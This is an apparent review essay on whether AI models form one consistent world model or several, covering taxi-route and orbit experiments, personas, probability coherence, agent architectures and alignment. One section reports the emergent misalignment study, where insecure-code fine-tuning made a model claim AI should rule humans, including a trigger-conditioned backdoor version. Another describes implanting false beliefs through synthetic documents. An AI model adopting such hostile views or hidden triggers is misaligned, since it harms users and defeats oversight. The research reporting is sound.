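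The researchers then forced the networks to take detours. At each turn, there was a 1 percent chance that they would replace the network's choice with a random possible turn. The share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent for the shortest-route network and from 96 to 52 percent for the traffic network. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa describes this as closing 1 percent of the streets, which makes the disturbance sound smaller than it was. The shortest-route network's training routes averaged just under 40 turns. At 1 percent per turn, about a third of routes that long would include at least one forced turn, and about 30 percent of the network's routes failed. Almost any detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin a route.

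Quanta Magazine attributes the drop to the lack of a consistent map, since a network with one could easily have rerouted. But the random-route network also lacked a consistent map, and 97 percent of its routes were still valid when the chance of a forced turn was 50 percent. Its training data included cars in many odd positions, while the shortest-route network's data included only cars on the best route. A consistent map would therefore be enough to handle detours, but it isn't necessary if a network's training has covered similar situations. This agrees with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, in which an agent's success constrains its model only on the facts that its goals depend on.

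Changing the training task can also make a network more consistent. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one. This encourages a network to treat different histories alike if they lead to the same future, as a network with an accurate map would. But it can also teach the network shortcuts that don't exist. Zhong and colleagues showed a very simple model only two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E. When they trained it to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D, which neither route contained, because C and D both lead to E.

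To prevent such shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues also trained their networks to predict their own internal state at each later step. On small street networks, they compared internal states for journeys with the same destination and next position. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.22 with ordinary training, 0.32 with four-step prediction and 0.38 with the additional training. They report that their method also made networks more robust to disturbances on the Manhattan routes.

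### Predicting orbits without the law of force

A network can predict a system's behavior almost perfectly without learning the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' next positions.

Johannes Kepler had predicted orbits from their shape, which is an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained that shape with a law of force, in which the pull between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

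F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

To test whether their network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on examples of the true force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions for other orbits. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on a single mass, through the cosine of a cosine. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true state of each system, the same search found Newton's law every time.

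Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. They all describe the same trained network, and each fits the network's predictions at a different random set of 1,000 points. A single complicated, wrong function could also produce five different formulas, because the search would find a different rough fit to each set. The network clearly had not learned Newton's law, but the formulas don't show that it had learned five separate laws instead.

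The researchers also tested three general-purpose language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor. The models were trained on a great deal of text about physics, so they may have learned the law but failed to connect it to these numbers. The experiment was small, with five solar systems per model, and newer models might do better.

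*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure on orbits largely to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. These networks learned to fit ellipses, as in Kepler's model. When the researchers also restricted a network to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's force internally. Similar networks can therefore learn either Kepler's model or Newton's, depending on how many past positions they receive. Either would be a single consistent model of an orbit, so the original failure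 does not show that transformers can learn only disconnected rules.

### What a bag of heuristics is

Researchers often describe the alternative to a world model as a *bag of heuristics*, meaning many narrow rules that each respond to some pattern in the input and favour certain outputs. Suppose a network has to add 47 and 38. One rule might favour answers ending in 5 whenever the last digits are 7 and 8. Another might favour answers between 80 and 90 when the numbers are about this large. Neither rule performs addition, but 85 is the only answer that fits both. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported rules of this general kind in language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024).

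If these rules always combine to give the correct sum, the network's answers to addition questions form one consistent picture, even though no single method produces them. Problems arise with unusual inputs, where the rules may favour different answers or none may apply.

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the game and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks' picture of the board was incomplete but good enough for predicting moves.

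Still, what the models learned was useful for other tasks, even without a complete picture of the board. One transformer that had already learned to predict moves was trained further to judge whether there were more black or white discs on the board. It was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training may often produce disorganised networks. They compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The others learned to copy those images through ordinary training. The outputs looked practically the same, but changing one connection in an evolved network could alter a meaningful feature of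 the picture, such as how far the mouth was open. Similar changes to the trained networks tended to distort the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles related things separately, and entangled because it mixes up unrelated ones. Their comparison shows that a network can produce perfect output with either kind of organisation. But each network draws only one image, so their suggestion that large language models have the same problem is still a hypothesis.

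### When a narrow lesson spreads

Some of the best evidence for unity in language models comes from training that had unexpectedly wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no hostile answers to these questions.

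If the model had a separate set of rules for programming, training it on insecure code should not have changed its opinions about humanity. But the effect also depends on what the training examples imply. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a version of the experiment in which the user asks for insecure code. The model is trained on the same answers but does not become generally hostile.

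Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker, and the model was then hostile only when the marker was present. A lesson held in one store can therefore affect behavior everywhere or only in one kind of situation. In both cases, the training mainly spread a way of behaving, so the experiments show little about whether the model's predictions agree with each other.

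In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose a different kind of unity, in which AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, whether they learned from text or from pictures. They measured this by checking whether two models treat the same items as most similar. More capable language models agreed more closely with image models, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 means complete agreement.

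Even complete agreement between two models would not show that either is consistent. Two people might both think of Nassau Street as close to the railroad and share all of Lewis's contradictory beliefs about which way the street and the railroad run. Huh and colleagues' evidence is therefore better evidence that models organise knowledge in a common way than that they hold a single consistent picture.

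### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can test transfer by training a model on a new fact and then asking about something that depends on it. Suppose they train it on articles claiming that a country has moved its schools from a five-day week to a four-day one. The model may repeat this when asked about school weeks. They could then ask how many lunches the schools serve in a year. With a million pupils and 40 weeks of school, the answer should fall from 200 million to 160 million. A model that repeats the new fact but still answers 200 million has stored it without using it to work out the number of lunches.

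In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models. They tested whether a model would use such a fact in estimates several steps removed from it and defend it when challenged, and whether the model's internal activity resembled its activity for facts it had learned normally. Neither putting the fact in the prompt nor directly editing the model's parameters produced a deep belief. Training on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often did, and the model then used the false fact much as it used true ones.

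This method was less successful with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Models gave up these implanted beliefs more easily, and probes could distinguish them from genuine ones. This suggests that a model's existing knowledge affects how firmly a new claim can be implanted. If that knowledge consisted of isolated local models, a claim that conflicted with other knowledge should have been no harder to implant than any other.

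A model can also apply a stated fact to its own behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

Models can also combine facts they never saw together. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No single training example contained enough information to identify the city, but the trained model could name it as Paris and answer other questions about it.

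However, *The Reversal Curse* (2023) had earlier found a failure of transfer. Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Like Lucille, who recognised the name Gretl but could not recall it, the model seemed to have information that it could use for one question and not for another. Models could reverse a relation when the original statement was in the prompt, so the failure was in what training had stored or in how the model retrieved it.

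### Choosing a character

A language model's answers may also contradict each other because they come from different characters. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a language model first learns to imitate many people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what each would write next. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Manheim had similarly suggested that a model's answers depend on the kind of speaker the text implies.

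Narrow training can have wide effects, possibly because a model trained on a text becomes more likely to act like the kind of person who would write it. Someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious character more probable. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave outputs saying that the United States has 38 states. That was true in the 1880s, and a person who used those names might well have lived then.

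Choosing a character is different from choosing a world model. A novelist can write one character who believes the Earth is flat and another who knows it's round, and still have a consistent picture of a world that includes both people. Similarly, a language model could assign a probability to each kind of speaker and predict what each would say. It would be inconsistent only if it made conflicting predictions about the same speaker in the same circumstances.

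Marks and colleagues give an example in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have meant the character to be wrong, in which case the writer's world model is fine, or may really believe the claim. An experimenter could try to distinguish these explanations by naming the speaker. If the speaker is a modern chemist and the boiling point the AI model gives still changes with an irrelevant detail of the question, the choice of character can't easily explain the change.

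The difference matters less to someone who relies on the assistant's answers. If the assistant plans a campaign for 38 states, it is using the character's beliefs as its world model, and the plan will be wrong even if the underlying model has a consistent picture of who believed what in 1885.

Some mistakes might come from a model's conflicting expectations about the assistant character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it is, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model expects the assistant to be knowledgeable but also to answer no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because these look like trick questions. If so, the model's views of the assistant conflicted even though its view of the sum was consistent. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and a bag of heuristics with a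 bad rule about yes-or-no questions could produce the same answer.

Characters are not completely separate either. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user flips a coin. Heads meant that the assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails that it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time, even though the user was reporting the result. Over many versions of the experiment, the model before assistant training typically gave both outcomes about the same probability, so the training had also changed what the model predicted about the coin.

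Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their theory explains the behaviour of AI assistants. Like other theories of context, it is easy to stretch to fit a result after the fact, because a defender can usually think of a character who would have given the answer the model gave.

### Whether consistency rises with capability

Language models' probability judgements often break the rules of probability, as people's do. For any two events A and B, for example,

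P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

The probabilities of two events must add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5, wind 0.4, both together 0.3 and at least one of them 0.8. The first two add up to 0.9 and the last two to 1.1, so no joint distribution can give all four answers. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found systematic errors of this kind in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), with a pattern similar to the one in human judgements.

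Better forecasters seem to make fewer such errors. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency partly by how much guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against a model's forecasts, as the seller did with the office manager. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to predict the real outcomes more accurately, as we would expect if competence limits inconsistency.

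But solving problems well does not guarantee consistency. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about how three people are seated. They measured how often each model solved puzzles whose clues allowed only one seating. They also tested whether it treated two descriptions of the same possible seatings alike, and how often it recognised statements that distinguish different possibilities.

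| Model | Puzzles solved | Same possibilities treated alike | Distinguishing statements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 18% | 23% |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 88% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 21% | 56% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 25% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 53% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 21% | 56% |

Models that solved more of the puzzles did somewhat better on the consistency tests, with a correlation of about 0.5 for the first measure and 0.6 for the second. With only eight models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but treated equivalent descriptions alike only 21 percent of the time, less often than GPT-3.5, so a model can solve the puzzles without being consistent. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are much more capable,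 so we can't infer from these results how consistent current models are.

A model's consistency also depends on how complicated its world is. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the movements of an agent along a line with two to five positions. With five positions, the networks' top prediction was always a legal move. But when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended only on the agent's position, the networks' answers matched the true positions less well on lines with more positions. So a more capable model might become more consistent about simple subjects while remaining inconsistent about harder ones it has only just begun to handle.

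More training data can help, but a change in design sometimes helps more. In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that networks learned a better map of positions from more data and a worse one when the positions were divided into more bins. By their formula, doubling the bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, as in the original orbit study, adding data eventually helped less, but cutting the bins to 128 greatly improved the map. The taxi networks also varied with their training data. The one trained on random routes had the most consistent picture of the city by every measure, although the one trained on the shortest routes was better at finding them.

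## AI systems built with one world model or several

Language models acquire whatever picture of the world they have as a by-product of predicting text. Some researchers instead build an agent around a world model, so they must choose between one model and several. Quanta Magazine reports that Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec AI institute Mila all think AI needs world models, but that view is compatible with either choice.

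### LeCun's configurable engine

LeCun's 2022 architecture has six modules. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of an agent that has to drive in a nail and has no hammer. The modules would work roughly like this:

1. The *configurator* takes the task and adjusts the other modules to suit it, for instance by making the robot look for heavy, solid objects.
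2. *Perception* uses the sensors to estimate the current state of the world, such as where the nail is and that there is a stone on the bench.
3. The *actor* proposes a sequence of actions, such as picking up the stone and striking the nail.
4. The *world model* predicts what would happen. It also fills in what the sensors missed, such as the far side of the stone.
5. The *cost* module scores the predicted outcome with one number, the robot's "discomfort". Part of this score is fixed, such as the penalty for damaging the robot, while a trainable part called the critic predicts later costs.
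6. *Short-term memory* keeps track of the current and predicted states and their costs.

The actor then adjusts its plan to lower the predicted cost. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so the robot can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, instead of trying actions at random. The robot takes the first action of its best plan, looks again and repeats the process. It can also react directly to what it perceives without planning, which is faster.

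The configurator is what would let one world model serve many tasks. Meta AI suggests that it might do this by changing the parameters of the other modules. The physics of braking shows how this could work. A car with locked wheels and a speed of v metres per second stops after about

v² / (2 × grip × 9.8) metres

A car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in about 7 metres on a dry road with a grip of 0.7, and in about 51 metres on ice with a grip of 0.1. The engine is the formula that gives both distances, and the configurator only has to set the grip. An agent that has learned on dry roads that doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance can estimate the grip of ice from a single skid, then predict the distance at any other speed. An agent with a separate model for ice would have to learn the effect of speed again.

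This example illustrates LeCun's argument from shared knowledge, which works here because the same formula holds on both surfaces. In deep snow, which piles up in front of the wheels, the formula fails and the shared engine would give the agent wrong predictions. The example also shows that a configurable engine can have one consistent model of the world, since grip is just another variable in that model.

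LeCun has since given another argument for a single engine. According to *Panel Discussion*, notes on a 2026 workshop, he said that people can do only one conscious task requiring a world model at a time. This is weak evidence, because a mind with many models would have the same limit if only one of them could control its attention at a time.

The configurator is also the least developed part of the design. In 2022, Meta AI listed how to build and train it as an open question. When James Manyika asked LeCun in 2026 about reasoning at different levels of abstraction, LeCun said that deciding which level to use for each problem was "a different story". Another group borrowed the name in *Closed-loop Multi-step Planning* (2024) for a module that stores sequences of simple control tasks, such as avoiding an obstacle, and modifies them to suit a goal. This module's task is narrower than reconfiguring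 a learned world model.

### What LeCun's group has demonstrated

LeCun now chairs the company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. His lecture *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) lists what his group and its collaborators had built by April 2026 and includes planning results from several systems. One of them, V-JEPA 2, learned from a million hours of video and then helped a robot plan its movements. These systems use a *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every pixel. In his slides, LeCun still calls the complete architecture a "long-term vision".

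The group has since tested a part of the design that uses several models. In *H-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, stacked up to four JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to get through a maze. The top level planned a rough route to the goal, and the first state on that route became a subgoal for the level below. The bottom level then worked out how to move the legs.

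Although nobody specified what the higher levels should ignore, they kept the ant's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. The ant reached its goal 73 percent of the time with three levels, compared with 18 percent with one, and planning took less computation.

H-JEPA is partly one model and partly several. The higher levels build their summaries from those of the bottom level, and all the levels learn together. But each level makes its own predictions, so the top level might predict that the ant will be at the next corner sooner than any leg movements could get it there. To coordinate the levels, the planner translates the lower level's prediction into the higher level's terms and searches for actions that bring the two as close as possible. This does not help if the subgoal itself is wrong. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) identifies such errors,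 which pass from one level down to the next, as a weakness of this kind of planning, along with the amount of computation it requires.

Alessandro Lazaric raised a related problem at the 2026 workshop. A plan to go to the airport makes sense only if the lower levels can reliably handle whatever happens on the way. He also doubted that every lower level is just a more detailed version of the one above. Moving a limb and crossing a room may require different information about the same scene.

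### Contexts joined by rules

An older approach from logic gives each context its own knowledge and makes the connections between contexts explicit. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (Bikakis and Caire, 2020) describes *multi-context systems*, in which each context has its own facts and rules of inference. A *bridge rule* adds a statement to one context depending on what other contexts contain or lack. Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense by hand, uses a similar idea.

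In their example, three software agents exchange information about a research article. The first knows that the article concerns sensors and CORBA, a technology for connecting programs on different computers. The second knows that Professor A wrote it. The third knows that ubiquitous computing is a type of ambient computing. Four bridge rules connect them:

- If agent 1 has "CORBA", agent 2 adds "middleware".
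- If agent 2 has "middleware", agent 1 adds "centralized computing".
- If agent 1 has "sensors" and agent 2 has "Professor B", agent 3 adds "ubiquitous computing".
- If agent 3 has "ambient computing", agent 1 adds "distributed computing".

At first, only the rules about CORBA and middleware apply, and agent 1 files the article under centralized computing. When agent 2 learns that Professor B is a co-author, the other two rules also apply, and agent 1 must file the article under distributed computing too. The two labels are meant to exclude each other, so the system has no *equilibrium*, meaning no state in which every context accepts its own beliefs and obeys all the bridge rules. The conflict came from the bridge rules connecting the agents, since each agent's own knowledge was consistent.

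Bikakis and Caire restore consistency by dropping the rule that leads from middleware to centralized computing, which leaves the article under distributed computing. Dropping the rule about ambient computing would also restore consistency, but it would leave the article under centralized computing. Logic alone can't determine which rule to drop, just as the sure-loss argument couldn't determine which of her estimates the office manager should change.

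### Averaging, multiplying and voting

Neural networks can learn the division into contexts instead. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Several small networks, the "experts", each make a prediction, and a gating network uses the input to give each expert a weight. The system's prediction is the weighted average. During training, the experts that predicted best for a given input learn the most from it, so each expert gradually specialises. COIN, the model of how people learn movements, divides its learning among memories in a similar way.

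Some large language models also have parts called experts, but these are not separate world models. *Mixtral of Experts* (Albert Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which every layer has eight experts and a router picks two of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. The router's choices were more closely related to a text's form, such as the indentation in computer code, and showed no obvious dependence on whether its subject was biology or philosophy. The experts also share the rest of the network, so removing one would not remove the model's knowledge of biology.

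A system can also multiply its experts' predictions. Suppose a household robot is looking for a mug, and two experts give these probabilities:

| | Shelf | Desk | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Product, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both experts give the desk a low probability, yet the product makes it certain, because it is the only place that neither rules out. This is correct if each expert has part of the truth about the same situation, for example if expert 1 rules out the dishwasher because it is empty and expert 2 rules out the shelf because it is bare. But if only one expert applies, as when they describe two different households and the robot has no information about which one it is in, the average is correct and the product is badly wrong.

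The product is also very sensitive to probabilities near zero. If each expert moved one percentage point from its most likely place to the place it had given zero probability, the product would give the desk only 36 percent and the other two places 32 percent each.

*PoE-World* (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, describes a system that learns to predict video games by multiplying the predictions of many short programs. A language model writes the programs, each of which predicts one aspect of the game, such as how a character falls or what happens when it touches a ladder. Before multiplying the predictions, the system raises each one to a power that reflects how well the program has fitted the observations, so a program with a power near zero has almost no effect. Each program is a local model, but together they produce a single probability distribution over what happens next.

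The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, combines the outputs of many models by voting. Hawkins thinks the cortex consists of thousands of similar units, each of which learns its own models of many objects. In Monty, the project's software, each learning module receives input from one small sensor and keeps a list of objects it might be sensing, with their possible positions and orientations. For example, a module whose sensor touches a curved handle might list a mug, a jug and a teapot, while another whose sensor touches a straight rim might list a mug, a glass and a jar. The modules vote by exchanging their lists, allowing for the distance between their sensors, and settle on the mug. Monty's modules are divided by sensor, so two of them may hold complete models of the same mug, and it has many stores of models even in a single context.

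### Comparisons on equal terms

To test whether several world models work better than one, researchers would have to give both designs the same data and the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they compared H-JEPA with a version that had the same data, training settings and number of levels, but whose levels all shared one representation of the world.

In the ant maze, agents that planned at three levels succeeded nearly twice as often when each level had its own representation as when the levels shared one. Separate representations had a smaller advantage in a task of picking up and placing a cube, and made little difference in the other two environments, where agents moved through four rooms or pushed a T-shaped block. Even with a shared representation, planning at several timescales did better on average than planning at a single level in all four environments.

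More levels didn't always help. In the maze, success rose from 39 percent with two levels to 73 percent with three, then fell to 63 percent with four. The three-level system did badly at pushing the block, probably because the recordings were short and it could use only 58 percent of the training steps available to a single level. The results come from three training runs and 50 tasks per environment, and the version with separate representations had some extra trainable parts. More importantly, the models differed in timescale, not context, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent should have separate models for the kitchen and the workshop.

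Jacobs and colleagues divided a task by type of input. Their networks learned to distinguish vowels recorded from 75 speakers. A mixture of experts reached the same accuracy as an ordinary network in about half as many passes through the training data. These networks were tiny by today's standards.

A network that divides work among modules also needs to find the right way to divide it. Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) on artificial data generated by several known rules. The networks did well when the researchers told them which module to use for each example. When they had to work this out themselves, their modules often failed to specialise properly, and they lost much of the benefit.

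PoE-World outperformed WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one large program for the whole environment, when both learned from short demonstrations of the games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The result favours writing and revising a model in small pieces, as PoE-World does. Those pieces combine into one prediction, so the result is not evidence for inconsistent models.

Some of the best transfer results come from sharing one world model across tasks. In *TD-MPC2* (2023), Nicklas Hansen and colleagues trained a world model on 70 simulated control tasks, then briefly on new ones. It did about twice as well on the new tasks as a model given only the same brief training. Because the first model had much more experience overall, the result shows that earlier learning is useful. The comparison didn't test whether several models with some shared parts would have done as well.

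The evidence on forgetting is harder to interpret. A network that learns one task after another often loses the earlier ones, because new training changes the parameters they depended on. Using separate parameters for each task prevents this. Niels Leadholm and colleagues report in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) that Monty learned 77 household objects one after another with little forgetting, while a standard deep network forgot much of what it had learned. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having many models, because the two systems also sense and learn in different ways, and a single Monty module would have the same protection, since Monty stores each object separately.

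None of these experiments measures both transfer and forgetting in two agents with equal data and computation, one using a shared model and the other using a separate model for each context. They therefore don't show that either design is better overall.

### Agents assembled from parts

Many current AI agents have several sources of knowledge for practical reasons. Upreti and colleagues describe the usual design as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools such as databases and web searches, and control flow, which determines the next step. The agent's knowledge is spread across the language model's parameters, the current conversation, notes stored from earlier sessions and whatever the tools return.

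For example, someone might ask an agent to book museum tickets and a hotel for a trip. The language model learned from old text that the museum closes on Tuesdays, but the museum's website now lists it as open every day. The stored notes and the calendar both show the trip starting on Monday, but the user has just mentioned moving it to Tuesday. The agent needs to discard the old closing day, as well as the old start date from both the notes and the calendar. If it checks the calendar when buying the tickets and the conversation when booking the hotel, it will use different start dates for the same trip.

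This kind of fragmentation differs from Lewis's because he had learned both of his maps of Princeton himself and could compare them in a moment. An agent's notes and tools may come from different companies, use different formats and change without notice. Upreti and colleagues point out that an agent with a good memory store may still fail to reconcile new information with it. They also list tool calls that contradict each other or ignore earlier results as signs of poor coordination.

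Upreti and colleagues think such agents need a further layer that monitors the whole run and steps in when something goes wrong. Detecting a problem is not enough, because language models can have signals about their own reliability and still not use them when choosing actions. Long tasks give these problems more chances to appear. They cite TRIP-Bench, a test with up to 15 user turns and more than 150 tool calls. Agents completed at most half of its easy tasks and less than a tenth of some hard ones. The scores don't measure how many failures came from conflicting information.

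### Making the model explicit

One remedy is to keep an explicit record of what the agent takes to be true. Upreti and colleagues would have the record cover how the environment works, what the tools do, what the agent can and can't do, and what the user wants. If the agent is planning a trip, for example, developers could look up the start date it is using and correct it in one place. Upreti and colleagues have not yet tested whether such a record improves agents' performance.

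LeCun wants an explicit model for a different reason, which is that it can be much smaller than a policy covering every goal. The Manhattan map from the taxi experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A table with the best next turn for every pair of start and destination would need about 21 million entries. If the goal could be to visit any set of intersections, there would be 2^4,580 possible goals, and no table could cover them. An agent with the map can work out a route for any of them, but it has to plan each time. A policy could also be compact if it computed its turns from something like a map, but then it would contain a world model.

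Bengio warned at the workshop that an agent planning with an explicit model will find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. If a map shows a bridge that no longer exists, for instance, the routes that look fastest will tend to cross it. He wants models to represent their uncertainty so that the agent can be cautious where it knows little. Keeping several models of the same thing is one way to do this, because disagreement between them can indicate uncertainty.

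Developers also disagree about whether an explicit world model should generate video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a single model that predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns them into video, so that people can check the predictions against what happens. The performance claims come from the model's developers. LeCun argues in his lecture that world models should not generate video, since much of the detail is irrelevant or impossible to predict. The abstract predictions he proposes leave out that detail, but a person can't check them just by watching.

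The argument for leaving the world model implicit is that training may already produce one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that one joint distribution over actions and observations can be used to make several kinds of prediction. From the situation, it gives the probability of each action, which is a policy. From the situation and an action, it gives the probable result, which is a world model in LeCun's sense. From two successive situations, it gives the action that probably connected them. A language model trained on descriptions of events gets practice at all three, so separate modules may be unnecessary. Leaving the model implicit also means designers don't have to decide in advance what the agent should write down.

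Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that language models are already a special case of world models, in which the state is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. But by that definition, the next state is the old text plus the new token, so predicting it requires no knowledge of the things the text describes, such as museums or bridges. Tests like the ones on taxi routes are still needed to find out whether a language model has such knowledge and whether that knowledge is consistent.

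Engineers can also combine the two approaches, as Wong and colleagues did by having a language model write a small probabilistic program for each question. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) calls for dividing a robot's total world model into modules and then integrating them. One framework it discusses, SERKET, requires every module to be a probabilistic model, so the modules can combine information in a common form.

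### Contexts, sharing and conflicts

Whichever design they choose, engineers have to decide how the agent will detect its context. In Zhu's formulation, the agent is told its task but has to infer its environment from what it has seen and done. LeCun's configurator likewise needs information from the other modules, because a request to drive to the shop does not include whether the road is icy. A gating network also needs some memory of what came before to distinguish contexts that look the same, as the mice did when they ran past identical walls.

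Engineers also have to decide what the contexts should share, which depends on how much data the agent has. Suppose a robot learns how far a box slides by pushing it ten times in the kitchen and ten times in the workshop, and the distances in each room have a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the robot keeps a separate average for each room, each average will typically be off by about 3.2 cm. If it pools all 20 pushes, the random error falls to about 2.2 cm, but the pooled average is also wrong for each room by half the true difference between them. Pooling is better on average if the rooms differ by less than about 4.5 cm. With 100 pushes in each room, it is better only if they differ by less than about 1.4 cm.

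An agent should share much of its model across places when it is new to its surroundings, and can use more separate models as it gains experience. A hierarchical Bayesian model can adjust this automatically by moving each room's estimate towards the average across rooms when data are scarce. An engineer can also share some parts of a model and keep others separate. For example, all roads could share the same relation between speed and stopping distance, while each road has its own value for grip.

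A system with several models needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. A mixture of experts uses its gating network, PoE-World uses learned weights on its experts, and Monty uses a vote. In a multi-context system, someone has to choose which bridge rule to drop. Many assembled agents rely on the language model, which may resolve the same conflict differently from one step to the next.

A fixed rule would be more predictable, but simple rules go wrong easily. If the agent always trusts the newest record, it will choose an old booking that the calendar copied this morning over what the user said last night. A better rule would require the agent to know what each source is reliable about. The calendar, for example, is good evidence of what the user has booked but poor evidence of when the museum is open.

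## What separate models mean for aligning AI

*Alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. An AI agent therefore needs to work out what people want from it, whatever world model it has. Alignment becomes harder if people use different world models in different situations, because their actions then depend on which model they are using as well as on what they want.

### What a thermostat setting reveals

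In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found that they understood thermostats in two ways. In the *feedback theory*, which is roughly correct, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace always runs at the same rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer without heating the room any faster. In the *valve theory*, the thermostat works like a tap, and a higher setting produces more heat per minute.

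Suppose someone comes home to a cold house, wants it to be 21°C, and sets the thermostat to 30°C to heat it faster. An AI that assumes everyone understands thermostats will conclude this person wants 30°C, and may overheat the house every evening.

An AI that knew about the valve theory would do better. Suppose that 10 percent of people who come home to a cold house want 30 degrees and the rest want 21. If 40 percent of the second group believe the valve theory and set the dial to 30, then out of every 100 people, 10 choose 30 because they want it and 36 choose it to reach 21 faster. Only about 22 percent of the people who choose 30 therefore want 30.

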